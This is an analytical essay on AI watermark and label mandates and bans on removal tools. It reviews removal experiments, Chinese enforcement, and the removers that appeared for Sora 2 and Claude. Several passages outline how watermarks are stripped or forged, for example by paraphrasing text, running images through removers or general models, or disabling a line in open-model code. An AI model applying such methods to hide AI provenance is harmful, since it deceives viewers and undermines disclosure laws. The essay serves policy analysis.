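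The filmmaker's clip is real footage, so a law that protects only AI marks would let her delete the record. Footage that is partly AI-generated is a harder case. The makers of *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary about gay and lesbian people fleeing persecution, used machine learning to cover their subjects' faces with those of volunteers. Viewers should know that AI altered the faces, and a mark disclosing this would endanger nobody, but the details stored with it could be dangerous. The AI Labeling Act requires the mark to include the system, its version, and the date and time, though not a user's personal information. If an employee uses AI to disguise a colleague's face and then leaks the clip, the employer may be able to infer from the time alone who was at work.

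The problem is more acute under China's rules, which require metadata that includes the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Providers also generally have to verify their users' identities, so someone with access to a provider's logs could perhaps trace the number to an account. A government critic who deletes the metadata to stay anonymous has an honest reason, but the authorities the critic is hiding from would decide whether the removal was "malicious."

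These concerns don't justify removing the statement that AI was involved, except perhaps where the label itself does unfair damage. Techdirt mentions people who write in a second language or use AI because of a disability, whose work would carry the same label as a fake. In most other cases, it would be enough for the law to protect the statement about AI and let anyone delete the rest. The C2PA standard lets later editors redact some entries and keep the others, but a frightened source is more likely to use a program that deletes all the metadata. Such programs have many uses besides hiding AI, so they should be legal under the American bill.

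Watermarks make the narrower rule harder to follow. A watermark that contains only an "AI" flag reveals almost nothing about the user, but if it also contains a serial number linked to an account, a source who wants to remove the number will usually have to destroy the flag too.

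## Experiments on how easily AI marks are removed

A ban on removal tools can limit removal only if people need a special tool. They don't need one for visible labels and metadata, since anyone can crop a picture or take a screenshot. Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) reports that users can now switch off the visible watermark on what they make with Google's Gemini models, while the C2PA metadata and the invisible SynthID watermark stay in the file. Most experiments therefore concern invisible watermarks.

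In a typical test, researchers mark some pictures or texts, process them, and count how often the detector still finds the mark. They usually set the detector so that about 1% of unmarked items trigger it by mistake. They also measure how much the processing changed the content, because destroying the content also destroys the mark. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, calls for shared benchmarks. Without them, rates from different studies are only roughly comparable.

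### Ordinary AI editing

Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested whether watermarks survive AI editing that isn't meant to remove them. They put eight research watermarks into pictures, then used five AI editing methods to make changes a user might make, such as swapping an object or the background. Detectors still found seven of the watermarks in at least 98.6% of the edited pictures. The eighth, a 2023 design called Tree-Ring, survived in only 63% to 80%, depending on the editing method.

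The gaps widened when the edited pictures went through one more ordinary step, such as compression or a change of brightness. On average, detectors then found Tree-Ring in 36% to 47% of pictures, three other watermarks in 80% to 97%, and the remaining four in at least 99%. After five AI edits in a row, Tree-Ring's detection rate was 6%, while five of the others were still at 100%. (Two of the eight watermarks are Lee and Cho's own designs, and one of those was among the strongest, but so were three by other teams.)

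Evidence is mixed on how well SynthID survives ordinary handling. Google DeepMind's own paper, *SynthID-Image* (2025), reports better resistance than earlier watermarks across a very wide range of alterations. *Beyond Generation* (2026) cites a study in which even basic alterations weakened the signal, though a weakened signal may still be detectable. According to PPC Land, SynthID's detector checks for the mark separately from reading the message inside it, so damage can destroy an identifying number in the message but leave the mark that flags the output as AI-generated.

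*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) distinguishes what an editing tool can do to a watermark from what its user intends. Someone who uses the tool to remove a blemish may also remove the watermark without knowing it was there, while someone else may use the same tool to remove it deliberately. A ban on removal would therefore do little to protect a watermark as fragile as Tree-Ring, whereas switching to a stronger one would help a lot.

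### A specialist remover

In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024), computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, present a program of the same name designed to remove image watermarks. They reasoned that an invisible watermark can survive cropping and compression only if it sits in the overall pattern of coarse and fine detail across the picture. The program disturbs that pattern while limiting visible changes. It needs no knowledge of the watermark and no access to the detector.

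The researchers tested the removal method on seven watermarks. Beforehand, the detectors found each watermark in every picture. Afterwards, detection ranged from 0% for two of the watermarks to 43% for StegaStamp, and Meta's Stable Signature fell to 4%. Two earlier removal methods had altered the pictures more but left StegaStamp detectable in at least 95% of them, so defeating it seemed to require specialist software at that time.

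UnMarker reduced image quality only slightly on a standard measure of visual difference, staying within the limit beyond which Kassis and Hengartner expect visible changes. But *DeMark* (2026), which presents a competing attack, calls the quality loss noticeable and says the program can take five minutes per picture. Kassis said "two minutes max" in paNOW's *Canadian researchers create tool to remove anti-deepfake watermarks from AI content* (2025). The program ran on a data-center chip that few people own but many can rent, and the code is free. The main obstacle for an ordinary user is probably getting research software to run, which a paid removal service could do for them.

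Kassis and Hengartner conclude that all seven watermarks became useless, because each detector caught fewer than half of the fakes put through UnMarker, while a coin toss would catch half. That comparison seems too harsh, because it ignores false alarms. Suppose a newspaper editor has 200 suspicious pictures, of which 100 are genuine and 100 are fakes put through UnMarker. A coin toss flags about 50 fakes and 50 genuine pictures. StegaStamp's detector flags about 43 fakes and one genuine picture, so the editor can rely on nearly every alarm. But the editor can no longer trust a picture just because the detector didn't flag it.

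The seven watermarks did not include SynthID. Kassis later told The Register that UnMarker had cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21%, according to United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*. The University of Waterloo's announcement, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, says only that the method worked more than half the time on various systems, including SynthID.

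Watermark developers have responded mainly with new designs. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) proposes one meant to withstand UnMarker. New designs help more here than they would have for DVDs, because the studios could not change DVD encryption, while a company can change its generator's watermark at any time. Every fake generated after the change carries the new mark, but pictures already in circulation keep the old one.

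DeepMind's paper also stresses that the danger from an attack depends on how a company deploys its watermark, including what information attackers can get. Kassis and Hengartner assumed that attackers could not use the detector. That no longer holds for SynthID, since Google released its detector to the public worldwide on October 7, 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*). Attackers with access to it could succeed more often than the published rates, unless Google limits or monitors access.

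### General-purpose models catch up

Removing marks may not always require specialist software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to five general-purpose image models with a short written instruction. They did not adapt the models or use any knowledge of the protection. The protections included watermarks on AI pictures and hidden signals that people add to their own pictures to stop AI systems from misusing them.

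The general models removed watermarks at least as well as four specialist programs, including UnMarker, and the more advanced models did better than the older ones. Pleimling and colleagues think an attacker with little skill could use them this way. They considered the VINE watermark the most promising design because it hides its signal in the broad features of a picture. However, a trivial edit that a viewer would hardly notice destroyed it.

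One of the watermarks they report defeating, PRC, had survived practically every ordinary edit in Lee and Cho's test. Both teams used versions of the same two image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, but with different settings and for different purposes. Lee and Cho asked for a changed picture, while the other team asked for one without the watermark. A tool ban would be hard to apply here because no court would find that FLUX's makers designed it primarily to strip watermarks. An act ban could in principle treat the two users differently, but a plaintiff would need evidence of what each had asked for.

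The duty to mark AI output may help a little where the tool ban fails. OpenAI marks the pictures its tools produce, so a forger who used one of those tools to remove Google's watermark would probably get a picture with OpenAI's marks instead. But four of the five models in the study can run on a user's own computer, where marking is much easier to avoid.

### The impossibility theorem

In 2023, University of Maryland researchers said they had broken every image watermark then available, but called a robust one "challenging, but not necessarily impossible," according to Afifi-Sabet, in *We broke them all*. Weeks later, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that in one important sense it is impossible. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. Their theorem says that no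 strong watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** For a request *x* and an output *y*, the attacker can compute a score *Q*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 for how well the output answers the request.
- **The attacker can make small random changes.** Each change has a reasonable chance of keeping the quality at least as high, and a long enough series of them can lead from one good output to practically any other.

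Given a marked output *y*, the attacker can then almost always find an output *y*′ that the detector does not flag, with *Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*). The proof assumes that a useful detector rarely raises false alarms, so only a small minority of the good answers to a request can trigger it. An attacker who moves randomly among the good answers for long enough, turning back whenever the quality drops, will almost certainly end up outside that minority. This holds even if the company keeps its detector and key secret.

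The attacker needs less computing power than the model that made the output, and judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as AI improves.

The theorem guarantees an output that is as good as the original but may differ from it. A student who wants the same grade doesn't care if the essay's argument changes. Ana, who asked an image generator for a burning oil refinery, may be happy with any convincing refinery. But a forger who needs a particular politician in a particular room can accept far fewer variations, and it is less clear that small changes could remove the mark and still leave an acceptable picture.

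The theorem does not rule out what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. These can make deception harder, help trace exact copies, and keep AI output out of training data, though they "will not foil a determined attacker." California's SB 1000 gives two options for a hidden mark, "permanent" or "extraordinarily difficult to remove." If the theorem's assumptions hold, no company can make a hidden mark permanent, and disputes will be about what counts as extraordinarily difficult to remove.

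Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three text watermarks. On average, detection scores fell below the usual threshold, and GPT-4's ratings favored the original texts by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that removal is even simpler in practice, because these marks consist of subtle word choices and even a fairly weak language model without a watermark can reword the text. Goedecke offers no experiment, but the argument fits OpenAI's own warning about paraphrase and translation.

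### Traces of removal

A forger usually wants a picture to evade the watermark detector and also pass as one that never had a mark. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, tested whether six removal methods achieve this. For each method, they trained a program to distinguish its results from ordinary pictures. The programs caught at least 99% of the results while wrongly flagging about 1% of ordinary pictures.

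They also took 150 marked pictures for each of five methods and counted how many results passed three tests at once: the PRC watermark was gone, the picture was still close to the original, and the forensic program detected nothing.

| Removal method | Watermark gone | Close to the original | Trace unnoticed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
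| WatermarkAttacker | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Watermarks in the Sand | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows an image version of the attack from the impossibility theorem. It removed every watermark, but fewer than half of the resulting pictures stayed close to the original, and the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

These results are impressive for the defenders but have limits. Each forensic program was trained on many examples of the removal method it was meant to detect, so it might miss a new one. Ordinary recompression, which often happens when people store or share pictures, reduced detection of UnMarker's output to 70%. In another test, attackers who could adjust their pictures against a fixed forensic program evaded it almost every time, although a newly trained program could detect the pictures again. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that a remover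 could in theory leave no trace, but only under idealized conditions that no current program meets.

Forensic detection could make removal easier to measure, since removing a mark may leave evidence, but platforms would have to handle false alarms. If one in every 1,000 uploaded pictures has been through a remover, a program that catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would be wrong in about ten of every 11 alarms. That is accurate enough for choosing which pictures to examine more closely, but not for penalizing the people who posted them.

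A trace also doesn't show that AI made the picture. The forensic programs' training data included photographs and artworks that had been run through the removers, so a genuine photograph can carry the same trace. In a lawsuit under an act ban, the trace could help show that somebody used a remover, but the plaintiff would need other evidence of who used it, why, and whether the picture had a mark to remove.

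### Forged marks

This literature has fewer tests of forgery than of removal. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes an audit of watermarks for one family of image generators. In that audit, a single marked picture could be enough to remove the mark or imitate it on other images, without the secret key or access to the model. Someone with one such picture might therefore be able to make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

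Many watermarks are weak because nothing links them to the particular picture they sit in. Signed metadata is linked to its picture, so the signature no longer matches if somebody moves it to a different one. Some newer watermarks try to get the same protection by tying the signal to what the picture shows. Lee and Cho mention one such design, SEAL.

Marking software can also damage other marks. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) treats adding a second watermark as a general way to remove the first. A ban could hardly cover this software, since other laws require AI companies to use it. A program that imitates one company's secret signal is much easier to ban. Photo editors don't imitate such signals by accident, and doing so has few honest uses outside research, so a test based on a tool's main purpose fits forging tools better than it fits most removal tools.

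### Which marks a tool ban could protect

| Mark | What is enough to remove it | What a tool ban could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | An ordinary photo or video editor | Dedicated removers, which people can do without |
| Provenance metadata | A screenshot, or many ordinary uploads | Dedicated removers, which people can do without |
| Text watermark | Rewriting by another language model | Dedicated removers, which people can do without |
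| Fragile image watermark | Often just ordinary AI editing | Dedicated removers, which people can do without |
| Robust image watermark | Specialist software, or a capable general-purpose model | Specialist programs and services, but not the general model |

The counts used for this table come from still images and text, and may not hold for audio or video. For example, a video gives a detector many frames in which to find the signal, but platforms often compress video heavily.

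A ban on removal tools would have the most to target where the mark is a robust image watermark. UnMarker only removes watermarks, so a ban on tools "primarily designed" for removal would cover it, though the AI Labeling Act would also require somebody to promote it. The same test could cover a website that runs a general-purpose model behind a "remove watermark" button, even though the model itself would stay legal. Closing the website would do little to stop customers who know what to ask the model for, though it would inconvenience the others.

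## AI marks in use: China, Sora and Claude

China has banned the supply of tools for removing AI marks since September 2025, so it is the main place to look for the effects of such a ban. In mid-2026, these tools were still cheap and easy to find there. Chinese regulators have released many figures about unlabeled content, but none on how many suppliers of removal tools they have punished.

The United States and the European Union have no clear ban on tools that remove AI marks. Such tools appeared there within days after OpenAI put a logo on Sora 2 videos in the fall of 2025, and again after Anthropic announced a watermark for text from its model Claude in August 2026.

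### Chinese penalties for missing labels

Most of the enforcement that the Cyberspace Administration of China has made public concerns unlabeled AI content. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, reported the first major action in February 2026. The regulator had ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 pieces of content.

On April 28 the regulator announced that it had punished three platforms for breaking the labeling rules. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem, and unspecified penalties for the individuals responsible. It does not name the platforms or mention any fines.

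Later totals are larger but cover much more than AI labels. The May figures in the table come from Yicai Global (2026), a business news service. The July and September figures come from the regulator's notices, carried by 凤凰网's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026) and 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

| Reported in 2026 | Action | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| February | 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items removed | AI content without a label |
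| April | Three platforms punished | Platforms' own labeling failures |
| May | 520,000 short videos removed and 68,000 accounts penalized since January | Labels on short videos generally |
| July | 14,000 AI products, 6 million items and 26,000 accounts dealt with; 1,300 AI goods delisted | Many AI abuses, including unregistered models, poisoned training data and missing labels |
| September | 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps dealt with | Mainly fake news, violent content, impersonation, harm to minors and bot accounts |

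Only the February figures count missing AI labels on posts separately, and they are small compared with what people upload. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026), an analysis for the Oxford China Policy Lab, puts video uploads across the Chinese internet at more than 130 million a day. Even if all 543,000 items were videos, they would equal about 0.4% of one day's video uploads.

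In early June, Qian still found many unlabeled videos on WeChat and Rednote that were obviously AI-generated. Nobody can tell how many of them had their marks stripped by a remover.

Yu Yonghe, who heads one of the regulator's technical bureaus, gave a more positive account in February, writing that the main Chinese generators had labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content in the first four months of the rules and that platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a translation of the article, also gives the results of an official survey taken one month after the rules began. About 76% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them recognize AI content. These figures suggest that large companies obey the duty to mark, but they don't measure how many marks people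 later remove.

### Chinese penalties for supplying removers

Yu promised firm action against people who provide tools that undermine the labels. On April 30 the regulator began a four-month campaign that named tutorials on removing AI labels and services that remove them as targets. In late June, 尹 (2026) reported in *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*, a Southern Metropolis Daily investigation, that the authorities had already dealt with some tutorial authors and tool sellers. The article gave no number and described no penalty.

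The official notices are no more specific. The 1,300 AI goods that disappeared from sale by July may include removers, many of which are sold through online marketplaces, but the regulator did not break the figure down. Its September notice describes seven kinds of offender, including accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels and chatbots that produced pornography, but none that supplied removers. Local offices may have acted against sellers without announcing it. That could put a seller out of business, but it would not deter others who never heard of the case.

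The labeling rules leave penalties to other laws. Chen Qiugu, a lawyer quoted in the newspaper's investigation, thought that advertising a product as a way to "remove AI" took it well beyond ordinary photo editing and showed bad intent. Chen also thought a seller who knew customers were using the tool for fraud or fake evidence could, in serious cases, be guilty of assisting online crime. Some sellers already describe their removers as photo-editing software for making duplicate pictures look different.

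### Removers for a few yuan

The newspaper's reporters searched a second-hand marketplace for terms such as "remove AI" and found dozens of removers, mostly priced at 1 to 10 yuan (roughly 15 cents to $1.50). They bought two, and also paid for membership of a teleprompter app, at 19.8 yuan a month, because it had many functions for removing watermarks and signs of AI.

They then generated pictures of handmade jewelry and posted them on several platforms without declaring that AI had made them. According to 尹, every platform labeled the original pictures as AI-generated within ten minutes. None labeled the same pictures after the reporters had run them through the tools. The platforms also did not label a processed picture that had carried a visible "AI-generated" mark. The made-up jewelry brand gained a few followers within days, and somebody asked how to buy the earrings.

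The test involved only a few sets of pictures, but it compared the same pictures before and after removal. The tools had overwritten the metadata, and some had also roughened the textures that detection programs look for. Zheng Jianpeng, the technical director of a compliance company, told the newspaper that the method was crude and that a real invisible watermark would survive it. Other experts explained that it worked because platforms mostly screen the metadata. Analyzing every uploaded picture would take a lot of computing power and slow down posting.

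According to Yu, the regulator chose metadata as the basic hidden mark because many smaller sites lacked the technology for watermarks, and it did not oblige platforms to detect AI content. The tool ban therefore has to protect a fragile mark on platforms that often check little else. The national standard reserves a field for security data that could expose tampering, but the field helps only if companies use it.

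There is no control group to show whether China would have even more removers without the ban. The government introduced the detailed labeling duties, the technical standard and the tool ban on the same day for the whole country, and nobody seems to have counted the removers on sale beforehand. Popular photo apps might openly offer a "remove AI label" button if the law allowed it.

The low prices are weak evidence that the ban has not reduced supply much, since sellers would presumably charge more than a few yuan for a remover if selling it were risky. Many listings showed only a blurry screenshot or a few words on a plain background, which suggests some caution. But the sellers still used terms that customers could search for, and many promised that processed pictures would pass the platforms' checks.

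Qian also found paid removal services on Taobao, one of China's largest shopping sites, and free removal code on GitHub. Chinese regulators have direct power over Taobao, so listings there would be a good measure of how hard they are trying to stop mark removal. Tracking the number of listings and their prices each month, before and after an enforcement campaign, would show whether it reduces supply for more than a few weeks.

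### Unmarked output from the generators themselves

A person in China who wants a picture without a visible label may not need a remover, because the rules let generators supply one on request. Qian describes how differently ByteDance, the owner of Douyin and TikTok, handles this in three of its services:

- Dramart, which makes short AI dramas, offers an unmarked version together with a clear explanation of the legal requirements.
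- Dreamina, an image and video generator, puts a visible watermark on free users' output and gives paying subscribers a clean version.
- Seedance 2.0, in the version for customers overseas, leaves out the watermark by default. People in China can reach it through a VPN, a service that hides where a user is connecting from.

The two domestic services must keep the metadata and log the request, so a customer who uses this legal route leaves more evidence than one who buys a remover for a few yuan. Dreamina's pricing might even increase demand for removers, because free users would otherwise have to pay for output without a label.

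AI companies also provide ways to remove their own labels, unintentionally or at least without advertising it. Qian reports that people have used the companies' watermark-removal features to erase these labels, and have found ways to download pictures without them.

The overseas version of Seedance leaves a larger gap. Someone who generates a video with it and posts the video on a Chinese platform has removed nothing, so neither the ban on removal nor the ban on tools applies. Posting the video without declaring it as AI content would still break a separate duty.

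### Sora 2's logo

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. Every video carried a visible logo of a small cloud with cartoon eyes, and its file contained C2PA metadata. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported soon afterwards that about half a dozen websites offered to remove the logo. The outlet tested three, and each removed the logo within seconds.

Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable. Code or services for removing visible watermarks had appeared within hours of earlier releases too. A court could hardly have acted that fast, since even the unusually quick order against RealDVD took days.

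These websites are about as fast and easy to use as the Chinese removers, even though only China, of the two countries, bans such tools. This is a reason to doubt that a ban makes them much less available. But the comparison is loose, because 404 Media tested whether a logo disappeared from a video, while the Chinese reporters tested whether platforms still recognized a picture as AI-generated.

404 Media also described an AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway. One copy without a watermark received almost five million likes on TikTok, and many commenters believed it was real. OpenAI said it kept internal search tools that could trace videos back to Sora. Those tools may help an investigator later, but TikTok viewers could not use them.

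Farid and Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, still wanted companies to use watermarks. Tobac thought metadata would work against less persistent users but not dedicated ones. Farid expected somebody to eventually release a similar generator without safeguards, and its users would have no marks to remove.

### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic's watermark is much harder to see than a logo, and harder to test. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude writes one word at a time, choosing among several plausible candidates. If "overcast" and "grey" both fit, Claude normally picks between them using a random number. With the watermark, the randomness comes from a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but a program with the key can check whether a long passage follows it. The method is a version of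 SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024.

The watermark consists only of a pattern in word choices, so anyone trying to remove it has to change the words. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to destroy it.

Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of Watermarks Remover, the best-known remover, in about five hours and published it as free code on GitHub. On August 13, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), summarizing a report by BleepingComputer, put the project at more than 4,500 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. Meyer admitted at that point that the tool could not yet remove the pattern in the words. Removers of this type often concentrated on metadata and hidden characters, which are easier to remove.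 Claude's text watermark doesn't use hidden characters, so deleting them has no effect on it.

The project had 11,000 stars by August 17, according to 36氪's *Claude水印一夜变废纸* (2026), and more than 14,000 two days later. By then the tool also rewrote the text, as Stanciuc explained in *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (2026), drawing on a Business Insider report. Meyer still did not guarantee that it would remove the watermark.

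Stars are a poor measure of use, because people can star a project with one click, without downloading it. More than 4,500 people had starred this project while its central function was missing. Some of them probably wanted to protest against the watermark, as Digg's users had protested with the AACS key. American searches for "AI watermark remover" also rose 60% in a week, but that doesn't show how many texts lost a watermark either, because many of the people searching may have been curious about the news.

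Stanciuc writes that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on August 2, but there may not have been many watermarks to remove in the first days. On August 14, Anthropic said that "future" models would carry the watermark and that it was still working on the older ones. Its help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, now lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some released long before August. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable when a developer changes certain settings that control word choice. A developer using one of those models might lose the watermark unintentionally, without using a remover.

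### Removers that nobody can check

Anthropic has released its watermark detector only in a private preview. Regulators, police, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and some other groups can apply for access, as can certain businesses that need to check their own output. Most people therefore can't check a text for the watermark, though anyone can check a file for Claude's C2PA metadata.

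Buyers of removers therefore don't know whether the product works, and sellers can claim almost anything. Nobody seems to have published a test of the removers against the detector, though independent researchers with access could run one. Until somebody does, the claim that these tools have defeated Claude's watermark is unsupported, even though Anthropic's own description implies that a thorough rewrite would defeat it.

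Keeping the detector private may hinder removal more than a legal ban would, because attackers can't test their edits against it. But honest readers can't check a suspicious text for the watermark either. The secrecy is also incomplete, because Google has published the SynthID-Text code. A programmer can use it to watermark text with their own key, run a remover on that text and check how much of the watermark remains. A rewriting method that reliably removes the watermark in this test would probably work on Claude's text too.

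### Whether Meyer's tool is legal

Lilian Edwards, an honorary professor at the University of Glasgow who works on technology law, considered Meyer's position soon after the release in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026). She concluded that the EU's AI Act does not bind him and that California's act has no criminal provisions for individual developers.

Anthropic's contract with its users is a more likely basis for a claim. Edwards found no direct mention of removing watermarks in the consumer terms, but the terms do forbid "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures." If Meyer has a Claude account, Anthropic could suspend it or sue him for breach of contract. Edwards doubted that the company would want the bad publicity.

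British law also makes it a crime in some circumstances to supply hacking tools. Edwards thought that a watermark remover probably did not qualify as one and that the necessary intent would be hard to prove. This seems right, because rewording a text does not involve breaking into anyone's computer.

Edwards also considered whether Anthropic itself might be breaking the AI Act by using a removable watermark. The act requires a mark to be robust only as far as technically feasible, and allows for the limits of each type of content, so a tool that removes the watermark does not prove a violation.

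Using a watermark remover can cause legal trouble even where the tool is lawful. Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat its use as strong evidence against someone they already suspect of deception. Removers will also help opposing lawyers, who can point to them when arguing that a missing watermark proves nothing.

Edwards thinks that, for now, most people will not bother with dubious outside software, and the watermark will remain useful in ordinary consumer and commercial settings. That is plausible for people with no strong reason to hide their use of AI, but a student who has such a reason can have another language model reword the essay.

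### Honest reasons to want a remover

Meyer said he supported giving credit for content but objected to a watermark that "treats authorship as a binary thing." Claude's mark can appear in text that Claude wrote or in text that a person wrote and Claude only edited. Some subscribers canceled over the new feature, and fiction writers worried about their reputations.

Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, pointed out that the AI Act does not require marks when a system only helps with standard editing, such as correcting grammar. Anthropic watermarks Claude's output anyway, but says that a proofread text contains so few of Claude's own words that the detector may find nothing. A corrected email would therefore often pass as unmarked. But when Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so a novelist who writes in Polish and has Claude translate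 the book will get a fully watermarked English text.

In China, even people who used no AI have a reason to want evasion tools, because platforms check unmarked content for signs of AI and make mistakes. Qian reports complaints from people whose own writing was labeled as AI because it followed a popular template. Some digital artists now livestream their work to prove that a human made it. Qian argues that false labels drive people to evasion tools, which make detection less accurate.

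One such case reached the Beijing Internet Court. A platform's algorithm classified an original text by a user named Tang as undeclared AI content. The platform hid the text, barred Tang from posting and rejected an appeal. It told the court that its detection method was a trade secret. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释* (费, 2026) reports that the court sided with Tang. The court found that nobody could reasonably expect a writer to keep drafts of a spontaneous post, and that a platform must give some explanation of its decision. The platform had to restore the text and delete the violation from its records.

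Some buyers of removers therefore deceive nobody. The Chinese tool ban addresses them only through the word "maliciously," and the removers sold for a few yuan work the same way whether the buyer is a wrongly accused artist or a fraudster.

### Google's option and what platforms show

On August 14, 2026, the day Anthropic explained its text watermark, Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that Google was making its visible label optional. A Gemini user who wants a clean picture for a presentation no longer needs a watermark-removal website, so these sites should lose some honest customers. Someone who wants to deceive others can also leave off the label, but the image will still carry the invisible SynthID watermark.

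Without the visible label, most people will learn that AI made a picture only if they check it themselves or a platform reads the hidden mark and tells them.

Platforms have a poor record of doing so. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with its C2PA metadata to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers it was artificial, in the video's description. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported an audit in which about 30% of 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms had received a label. Both tests are more than a year old, and they measured whether viewers saw a notice, which a platform may not show even if it keeps the metadata.

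The Chinese platforms in the jewelry test did better with untouched pictures, labeling them all within minutes. Legal duties may explain the difference, but a few pictures of earrings are much weaker evidence than an audit of 516 posts. The ban on removers had no visible effect when the reporters paid a few yuan to have the labels removed.

Edwards cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that no major platform was yet using watermarks to filter content, as opposed to labeling it. If a platform also doesn't display the mark, an uploader gains almost nothing by removing it, and a law that prevented its removal would not inform viewers there.

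## Which lessons carry over to AI watermark mandates

A ban on removing marks can protect a mark only if it exists and someone would otherwise have removed it. Experience with copyright law suggests how such a ban affects suppliers, but provenance marks differ from digital locks in ways that make a ban more useful in some respects and less useful in others.

### How marks differ from locks

One decrypted copy of a film can supply everyone, but the mark has to be removed from each new AI fake. This is the best reason to expect more from a ban on mark-removal tools than from the ban on DVD-copying tools, since shutting down a supplier can still hinder fakes made later. AI companies can also break old removal tools by changing their watermarks.

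That advantage shrinks when a single fake does most of the damage, because the forger has to strip only one mark. A press release from the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026), describes an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that went viral in May 2023 and set off a dip in the stock market.

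Enforcement is a bigger problem for AI marks than for the locks on films. Film studios lose money when people break their locks, so they pay for lawyers. AI marks protect viewers, who usually never learn that somebody removed one, and the company that added the mark may not mind losing it. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 bills and laws from the United States and the European Union, points out that providers may think disclosures discourage people from using their tools. It cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried a watermark.

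Regulators would therefore have to do most of the enforcement. Letting more private parties sue carries a risk that EFF (2025) described for section 1202, the copyright rule on labels. High and unpredictable statutory damages push people to settle even when their use was lawful, and "copyright trolls" have made a business of this. The AI Labeling Act partly avoids the problem by setting no minimum damages and letting only AI companies and large platforms sue privately, but those companies may have little interest in suing.

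A lock also gets in the way of honest customers. People who wanted to back up a DVD they had bought had to break its encryption, and they made up much of 321 Studios' market. An AI mark doesn't stop anyone from looking at a picture, so most honest people have no need to remove it. The market for removers should therefore be smaller, and fewer companies would find it worth risking a lawsuit to sell them. But the remaining customers include the people with the strongest reasons to evade the law. Edwards expects ordinary users to go along with automatic marks and the unscrupulous to avoid them, and compares the prospect to "the hopeless history of mandatory spam labelling."

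A ban on removing AI watermarks would be weaker than a ban on breaking copy protection mainly because a forger may not need to remove anything. Someone who wanted a copy of an encrypted film had to break the lock or find somebody who had, but a forger can use an image generator that doesn't mark its output. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, removing the watermark from Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, "amounts to commenting out a single line in the source code," which means telling the computer to skip that line. Fábrega and colleagues know of no watermark for open models that users cannot trivially remove, and think it is unclear whether one is possible.

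Provenance marks, unlike encryption, are also lost by accident. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

### How much a perfect ban could add

The share of AI content that reaches readers with its mark intact is the product of three other shares:

*R* = *c* × *h* × *k*

- *c* is the share of AI content that is marked at creation.
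- *h* is the share of those marks that survive ordinary handling, such as uploading and compression.
- *k* is the share of the remaining marks that nobody strips on purpose.

A perfect ban would end deliberate stripping, raising *k* to 1 and leaving *c* and *h* unchanged. The most a ban can add is therefore *c* × *h* × (1 − *k*). A ban that prevents a quarter of the stripping adds a quarter of that amount.

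Nobody has measured all three shares, so the numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Illustrative scenario | *c* | *h* | *k* | Marked content reaching readers | With a perfect ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI content | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% | 40% |
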